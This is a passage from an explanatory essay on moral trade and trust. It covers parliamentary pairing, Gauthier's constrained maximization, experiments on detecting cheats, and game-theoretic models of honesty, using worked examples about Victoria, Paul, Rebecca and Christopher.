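The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates who helped enforce agreements informally. The two sides dispute how far that network extended and how much it relied on the law. Bernstein (2019), in *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks*, reread more than 200 of the letters and found close clusters of traders linked by a few connections between trading centers. She argues that such a network could have supported long-distance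 trade with little or no help from the courts. The news would only have had to pass between clusters, and a few well-connected merchants could have carried it.

Abūn's case also shows the harm that accusations can do. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or expanding his circle of associates.

### Pairing in Parliament

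Members of the British House of Commons have long made a trade much like Rebecca and Christopher's. In a practice called pairing, a government member and an opposition member whose votes would cancel out agree to stay away from the vote. The parties' whips, who organize their members' votes, arrange most pairs. The House doesn't enforce them, but it publishes the names of everyone who votes, so a member who breaks a pair can't hide it.

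The whips also have to know who is paired with whom. In December 1996, Labour and the Liberal Democrats compared lists and discovered that Conservative whips had paired the same three Conservatives with absent members of both parties. Each agreement had looked sound on its own. Both parties then refused to pair with the Conservatives.

On July 17, 2018, Jo Swinson, the deputy leader of the Liberal Democrats, was at home with a newborn baby. She was paired with Brandon Lewis, the chairman of the governing Conservative Party. Lewis skipped the earlier votes that afternoon but voted in two close ones on Brexit. The government won one by 307 to 301, so his vote didn't decide it. Lewis apologized, and the government called it an honest mistake. Press reports said that the Conservative chief whip, Julian Smith, had also asked other members to break their pairs, and that they had refused.

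The theory of repeated games could explain the timing as well as a mistake could. The formulas above assume that cheating saves the same amount every time. With Victoria's original numbers, the rest of the deal is always worth $3,600 to her, which is more than enough to deter her from cheating when it would save her $400, but not when it would save her $5,000. A government that fears losing a crucial vote may likewise value that one vote more than years of future pairs. In a market experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, players cooperated less in rounds when they knew cheating would pay more.

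Pairing continued after the incident, but some members no longer relied on it. In January 2019, the Labour member Tulip Siddiq turned down a pair, postponed a caesarean and came to the Commons in a wheelchair to vote on the government's Brexit agreement. Later that month, the House approved a trial of proxy voting for new parents, which it made permanent in 2020. A member on leave can now choose a colleague to vote for them instead of trusting an opponent not to vote.

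The value of a pair also depends on what the absent member would have done without one. If Swinson would have stayed at home anyway, the Conservatives got nothing in return for giving up Lewis's vote. A member who secretly means to abstain, perhaps because they disagree with their own party, can offer to pair and remove an opponent's vote without giving up one of their own. Nobody can detect this from the published lists, because a paired member is absent either way. We know what Siddiq would do without a pair only because she refused one and made the journey.

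### Why repetition does not reveal the default

Ten years of kept promises would give Victoria good reason to believe Paul will keep the next one. But they can also make her less sure that the deal changes what he does, since promises are easiest to keep for people who would have done what they promised anyway.

A long record of keeping a deal can increase factual trust while reducing counterfactual trust. Suppose Victoria deals with a stranger and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that he would have been vegetarian anyway, in which case he would never slip. A committed meat eater who means to keep his word has a 10 percent chance of slipping each year, and she would notice if he did. After five years without a slip, she should raise her estimate that he would have been vegetarian anyway from 20 to 30 percent, and after ten years to 42 percent. According to the earlier table, a doubt of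 that size puts the deal close to collapse.

Paul's conduct before Victoria first suggested a trade is still better evidence, but it becomes less relevant every year. His conduct between deals can't replace it if he expects another offer.

Victoria could insist on a trial year without a deal before she paid a stranger anything, but a stranger who knows about the trial can change what he eats to pass it. Suppose he prefers vegetarian food, would lose $50 of enjoyment by eating meat for a year, and values Victoria's yearly donation at $400. If he eats meat during the trial, he can then get the donation every year for eating what he likes. With a δ of 0.9, those future donations are worth $3,600 to him. A committed meat eater would gain only $1,800 from passing, because he gives up $200 of enjoyment each year of the deal. The trial would have to last 21 years before the man who prefers vegetarian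 food lost more by pretending than he gained.

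## Known character

Even after Paul has kept his promises for ten years, Victoria can't tell what he would have eaten without the deal. But if she knows he is truthful, she can ask him, because a truthful person will say what they think they would have done, even when another answer would earn them more. Deposits, receipts and the threat to stop dealing can't secure an honest answer to that question.

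Known character is a lasting trait, such as truthfulness, that others can recognize before making a deal. It can lead someone to keep an ordinary promise even when no future reward or penalty would, as with the last of Rebecca and Christopher's $100 payments. Ord thinks doubts about what people would have done without the deal are smallest in short deals between friends or "people of known moral character."

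Truthfulness could undo adverse selection. In the earlier example, Victoria lost money whatever single price she offered to strangers. Suppose she instead asks each stranger how likely he is to eat meat without a deal, and pays him $450 times his answer. A truthful man who says 50 percent gets $225 for a promise that costs him $200 and is worth $300 to her. She gains an average of $75 from each truthful stranger. A liar says 100 percent and collects $450 for a promise worth $300 on average, so she loses $150. She comes out ahead if more than two-thirds of the strangers are truthful and, unlike the students who planned to buy daffodils, predict their own behavior well.

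### Gauthier's argument for being trustworthy

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that even someone who cares about nobody else benefits from becoming a person who keeps agreements. He was answering the Fool, a character in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why anyone should keep a covenant when breaking it would benefit them more. According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), Gauthier wanted a moral answer rather than Hobbes's political one, which was a sovereign powerful enough to punish cheats.

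David Gauthier compared two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever best serves their own goals at the time. A constrained maximizer keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with people who seem disposed to do the same, even when cheating would serve their goals better. With everyone else, a constrained maximizer behaves like a straightforward one. This is more than farsighted self-interest, because a constrained maximizer would keep a promise to a partner who had already done their part, even if nobody could check.

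A cheat does better in any single deal but gets fewer deals if other people can recognize cheats. Gauthier's early version of the argument implied that people could see each other's dispositions perfectly. After the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed this out, Gauthier assumed only that people are "translucent," meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but are sometimes wrong.

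To see how good these judgments must be, suppose Victoria meets a stranger for a single deal. As before, each side loses c by acting and gains v if the other acts. Let r be the share of people who are constrained maximizers. Let p be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward maximizer for a cooperator, and the straightforward maximizer sees the opportunity to cheat. In all other cases, there is no deal and nobody gains or loses.

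If Victoria is a constrained maximizer, she can expect

rp(v − c) − (1 − r)qc

The first term is her gain from deals with people like herself, and the second is her loss to cheats. If she is a straightforward maximizer, she gains only when she fools someone, so she can expect

rqv

The first amount is larger than the second if

p/q > v/(v − c) + (1 − r)c/(r(v − c))

Victoria values Paul's vegetarian year at $800 and pays $400 for it, so v is twice c and the condition becomes p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r. Gauthier's numerical example has payoffs in the same proportions. If half of all people are constrained maximizers, p must be more than three times q. When p is 60 percent and q is 20 percent, constrained maximizers and cheats both expect $80 from each meeting. If people got better at recognizing each other and p rose to 75 percent, a constrained maximizer would expect $110 and a cheat still $80.

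| Share of people who are constrained maximizers (r) | p/q must be above |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 |
| 75% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 10% | 11 |

A trustworthy person among cheats therefore needs to be a very good judge of character. Doubt about what the other person would have done without the trade also raises the threshold. If Victoria thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other person would have acted anyway, the value at stake for her falls to $480. p must then be 11 times q, even if half of all people are constrained maximizers.

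Gauthier also requires the terms to be roughly fair. Uzan-Milofsky explains that someone who cooperated on any terms that left them even slightly better off would be easy to exploit.

The argument depends on keeping cheats out of deals, and Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier never explains how to do this. She imagines a group of athletes who agree not to take steroids. If an athlete suspects that one competitor will break the agreement, he can't take steroids against that competitor and stay clean against the others. Victoria doesn't have this problem with Paul, because she can turn him down and deal with someone else. On a matching platform, though, everyone on one side shares the partners who turn up on the other.

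Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, finds a different gap in the calculation, which treats r as fixed and so arguably applies only to one person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing what kind of person to be, r depends on their choices, and each person has to guess what the rest will do.

### Seeming trustworthy without being so

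People win deals by being taken for constrained maximizers, so a good enough actor would get the deals and could cheat as well. Gauthier's argument therefore needs translucency, which Koons (1994) states as the premise that people are more likely to take someone for a constrained maximizer if that person really is one.

Even a sincere person has a reason to change later. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, considers someone who acts second and who adopted a trustworthy disposition so that the other side would perform. Once the other side has performed, she gains nothing more from the disposition, so by the same reasoning she should drop it and cheat.

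MacIntosh sees two ways to understand the disposition, and thinks each is a problem for Gauthier. It could be a fixed mechanism, like a habit or a compulsion, that makes Victoria keep her word whether or not she wants to. Others could then rely on her, but it is hard to call her act free or rational. Or she could have come to value keeping faith with people like herself. With her numbers, cheating a partner who has already performed saves her $400, so if keeping her word is worth more than that to her, she does best by keeping it. But then she is doing what she most wants, and nothing constrains her. MacIntosh prefers this second account. It fits most people's idea of an honest person, and it suits Paul's purposes just as well, provided he can tell she has this preference.

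In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt and sympathy lead people to keep promises even when they would gain by cheating. He also argued that these emotions show in people's faces, voices and movements, which may help others tell whom to trust. Many of these signs are hard to produce at will, and someone who feels no guilt has to fake them continuously.

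Frank didn't expect cheats to disappear, because checking people's character takes effort. Suppose Victoria gains $400 from a trade with an honest partner and loses $400 to a cheat. If she spends $100 getting to know possible partners, she can deal only with honest ones and gain $300. She does better on average by skipping the checks when more than 87.5 percent of people are honest. Cheats then do well, and their numbers grow until checking is worthwhile again. So a population can settle at mostly honest people and a few cheats, where anyone who stops checking risks dealing with a cheat.

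### Can people recognize a cheat?

Frank tested his idea with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in an experiment published in 1993. Strangers talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing they would then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for money with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but they chose in private and nobody could enforce a promise. Each player also predicted what the other two would do.

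Players cooperated in about 74 percent of their choices. They were right 81 percent of the time when they predicted that someone would cooperate and 57 percent of the time when they predicted that someone would defect. Picking people at random would have identified defectors only 26 percent of the time.

That accuracy is impressive after half an hour, but it may not be enough for Gauthier's argument. The figures imply that players recognized about 89 percent of the cooperators and mistook about 60 percent of the defectors for cooperators. If two players' judgments of each other are independent, p is about 1.5 times q. With Victoria and Paul's payoffs and 74 percent cooperators, p would have to be more than 2.3 times q for trustworthiness to be the better strategy. At this level of accuracy, it would be better only if each side's act benefited the other almost four times as much as it burdened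 the person doing it.

Later experiments mostly support the basic finding. The economist Jeannette Brosig replicated it even after excluding predictions about players who had openly said they would defect. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) replicated it in three more studies. They consider the original design a good test because the players knew the game was coming, so defectors had a reason to hide their plans.

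But *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports the opposite pattern when people chose their partners. Players rejected would-be cooperators more often than would-be defectors. The researchers had expected players to do no better than chance, but they did worse. Moral traders usually choose whom to deal with too, which gives anyone who plans to cheat them a strong reason to be charming.

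People also judge character by moral opinions. In 2016, the psychologists Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported five studies of how people see those who accept or reject harmful trade-offs. In the best-known dilemma of this kind, pushing a man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants saw people who rejected such trade-offs as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them more in games played for money.

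Everett and an international team later ran a similar test with almost 24,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants trusted leaders less if they would harm some people to save more, and trusted them more if they would help everyone equally instead of favoring their own country. So a donor like Paul may gain trust by helping strangers in distant countries, as long as he doesn't seem ready to sacrifice someone for the cause.

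These studies measured whom people trust, but not whether those people deserve it. Jillian Jordan and three colleagues looked at both in two experiments published in 2016. In the first, participants could help someone at a cost to themselves, and could check the exact cost before deciding. More of them helped without checking when other people could see how they had decided. Others then trusted these helpers more than those who had checked first, and the helpers who hadn't checked were in fact more trustworthy. The second experiment, which measured how long people spent considering the cost, found the same pattern.

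A partner who never works out whether cheating would benefit them is therefore a better choice than one who works it out and decides against it. However, these experiments all concern how people will act, and none tested whether people can recognize a partner who will be honest about what that partner would have done without a deal. Someone who never breaks a promise might still exaggerate when bargaining.

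### Promises that nobody can enforce

Suppose Rebecca has already sent her $1,000 to Oxfam, and Christopher can secretly give his to gun control. The outcome scores 8 on his moral scale if he keeps the deal and 14 if he breaks it. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Ord points out that if nobody can enforce a deal and no reputation is at stake, most forms of consequentialism imply that keeping it is wrong.

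Consequentialists generally don't mind who brings about a good result, so they should see a great deal of value in moral trade. But a partner who knows their theory has a reason not to trust them, so they depend more on enforcement than other people do. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. Ord suggests that a rigid duty not to lie or break promises could help a deontologist to trade, because others can trust her to keep the deal and to tell the truth about herself.

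This helps with defaults only if the duty covers more than literal falsehoods. Paul could truthfully tell Victoria that he ate steak last night and leave out that he plans to give up meat next week. Others must also be able to tell that she takes the duty seriously, since anyone can claim to.

Consequentialists have several replies. In the essay *Integrity for Consequentialists*, Paul Christiano proposes changing the usual calculation by imagining that choosing an act would let everyone know he is the kind of person who chooses it. If he is tempted to break a promise, he counts the harm that would have followed if the other person had known he would break it in these circumstances. If Rebecca had known that Christopher would give his money to gun control, she would never have made the deal, and he would have scored 0. By this test, Christopher compares 8 for keeping his word with 0 for breaking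 it, so he keeps it.

The same test applies to statements about defaults. If Paul considers exaggerating how likely he was to go on eating meat, he has to imagine that Victoria knew he was someone who exaggerates. She would then ignore what he told her, and he would lose any deal that depended on it. The test still allows some broken promises, because a partner's knowledge is only one consideration and an emergency could outweigh it.

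But in the secret case, Rebecca doesn't know, and Christopher needs a reason to act as if she did. MacIntosh raised this difficulty about Gauthier. It may be best to be the kind of person who follows the policy, and yet better to make an exception today. Frank's experiment partly resolves it, since people hide their intentions less well than they might hope.

Other consequentialists defend ordinary norms of honesty by pointing to their effects. A broken promise can damage a person's reputation, the reputation of any group they belong to, and the general trust that everyone relies on. People who break a norm for a good cause tend to overlook some of this harm. For example, the two founders of GiveWell once promoted it on blogs and forums without revealing their connection to it. When this came out, they published a full account, apologized and wrote to every existing donor, but the deception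 still hurt GiveWell.

This argument works best for lies that people eventually discover. People will probably never discover that Paul lied about what he would have eaten, so the lie poses little risk to his reputation. He would suffer most of the harm only if he lied often enough to become careless about it. Consequentialists who want others to believe what they say about their defaults therefore need something like Christiano's policy, or a plain refusal to lie.

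### How much morality is enough?

Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, calculates what a limited amount of principle can do for trade. In the model, two people each have an even chance of being the buyer or the seller of an item. Before they learn which, each chooses a price to ask as seller and the highest price they would pay as buyer. Each cares partly about their own gain and partly about how they would do if the other person followed the same plan. The second concern comes from Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. With κ for the weight on this concern, each person maximizes

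(1 − κ) × (own expected gain) + κ × (own expected gain if the other person used the same plan)

Suppose the item costs the seller $400 and is worth $600 to the buyer. Two selfish people can fail to trade if each would ask for $700 as the seller and pay at most $300 as the buyer. Neither can do better by changing their plan alone. But someone with even a little Kantian concern will notice that they wouldn't accept their own offer. They can change both their prices to $500 without losing anything, since the other person's prices still rule out a deal, and their plan would now work if both used it. The other person has the same reason to change. The only stable outcomes are then those in which both name the same price and always trade.

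Rivero-Wildemauwe proves that any κ above 0 and below 1 is enough for this, even if the seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the item. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply, because every trade is known to be worthwhile. A little morality only leads people to settle on a price that suits everyone.

The results are weaker when buyers don't know the quality of what they are buying. If even the bad items are worth trading and good ones are common enough, people who are only slightly moral still make every worthwhile trade. If good items are too rare, no pair of fixed plans is stable. If the bad items cost more than they are worth to the buyer, people need to be very moral to trade only the good ones.

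Doubt about defaults often resembles this last case. Suppose a committed meat eater's promise costs him $400 and is worth $600 to Victoria. Another man will almost certainly become a vegetarian anyway, so his promise is worth only $50 to her, less than the $100 it would cost him to keep records for her. By Rivero-Wildemauwe's formulas, trade can be limited to committed meat eaters if they make up at least 60 percent of sellers and κ is at least 0.86. If κ were lower, sellers who would become vegetarians anyway would be tempted to sell their promises too.

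Caring about the other person is less effective. If the item costs $400 and is worth $600, two altruists can still fail to trade unless each values the other's gain at more than two-thirds of their own. When sellers don't know what buyers would pay, some worthwhile trades can fail unless people value the other's gain as highly as their own. When some items aren't worth trading, strong altruism makes the best outcome possible but doesn't rule out a worse one in which people trade those items too. In this model, asking whether they would accept their own offer is what prevents failed deals, but altruists instead take the other person's plan as given and ask how to help.

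### When only some people keep their word

Victoria may know that some strangers are honest without knowing which. Alger and Renault (2006), in *Screening ethics when honest agents keep their word*, study how to write a contract in this situation. In their model, an honest person who has signed a contract that asks her to report something reports it truthfully, but before signing she will misdescribe herself if it gets her better terms. A plumber, for example, might inflate the cost of a repair unless he had discussed the uncertainties with the owner beforehand.

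An employer wants to know whether a job turned out to be easy or hard. A dishonest worker will only admit that it was easy in return for extra pay, and honest workers would like that pay too, so the best contract depends on how common honest workers are.

- If dishonesty is likely, the employer should treat everyone as dishonest and pay them all enough to make the truth worthwhile.
- If dishonesty is unlikely, the employer should pay according to what workers report, and accept that the few dishonest ones will always say the job was hard.
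- If honesty and easy jobs are both likely, the employer can do better by offering a choice of contracts. One of them is profitable only to someone who is willing to lie about the job later, so honest workers don't want it and the employer can pay them less extra.

Victoria could borrow the idea of committing first. Before asking a stranger for his default, she would agree with him that he will report it truthfully and that a fixed formula, like the $450 one, will set the payment. Some people who would exaggerate during bargaining might feel bound to answer honestly once they had given their word. The agreement wouldn't change what a liar said, so she would still need most strangers to be honest.

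A contract can also affect how honest people are. Alger and Renault (2006), in *Screening Ethics When Honest Agents Care About Fairness*, consider people who tell the truth only if the contract doesn't let liars do well too often. They find that if these people are even slightly intolerant of lying, an employer can't pay dishonest people to tell the truth while giving honest people nothing extra.

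The paper's evidence suggests that character is real but depends on circumstances. When managers at one company led staff to believe that checks had become less strict, while still monitoring them closely, only some employees began to shirk more. But psychologists have found since the 1920s that honesty varies with the situation, including whether people need money, fear getting caught or feel fairly treated. Victoria should therefore give more weight to how Paul has behaved when he had something to gain by lying than to a general reputation as a good person.

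### Why friends are both better and worse partners

Ord says that friends are more likely to have acted without getting anything in return, and that what they say about this is more reliable. These points are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because friendship can raise g, the chance that the other person would have acted anyway, and also make it easier to find out what g is.

Suppose some people have a g of 0.1 and others a g of 0.7, and all are 90 percent likely to be vegetarian under a deal. By the earlier formula, with $800 at stake and a cost of $400, Victoria gains $240 from a deal with someone in the first group and loses $240 from a deal with someone in the second. Half of the strangers she meets belong to the first group, but only a third of her friends do, because more friends would have given up meat for her sake. Only her friends will tell her which group they are in.

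| Whom Victoria deals with | Average g | Her average gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, without knowing their g | 0.4 | $0 |
| Friends, if they didn't tell her their g | 0.5 | −$80 |
| Friends who tell her, so that she deals only with those at 0.1 | 0.1 for those she deals with | $80 |

Friends are better trading partners for Victoria than strangers because an honest friend will tell her when a deal isn't worth making. This advantage disappears if friends are too polite to tell her or don't know themselves. If she had to trade without knowing what they would do otherwise, friends would be worse partners than strangers. Victoria can also ask for a favor before she offers a trade. If Paul agrees to give up meat because it matters to her, she needn't offer him anything in return. If he refuses, she learns something about what he would do without a trade.

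The ideal trading partner may be someone whose honesty you trust but who has no particular wish to please you. Rebecca and Christopher come close to this. They work together, so each has had the chance to see whether the other is honest, and they have opposing views on guns, so neither would have been likely to give up their donation as a favor.
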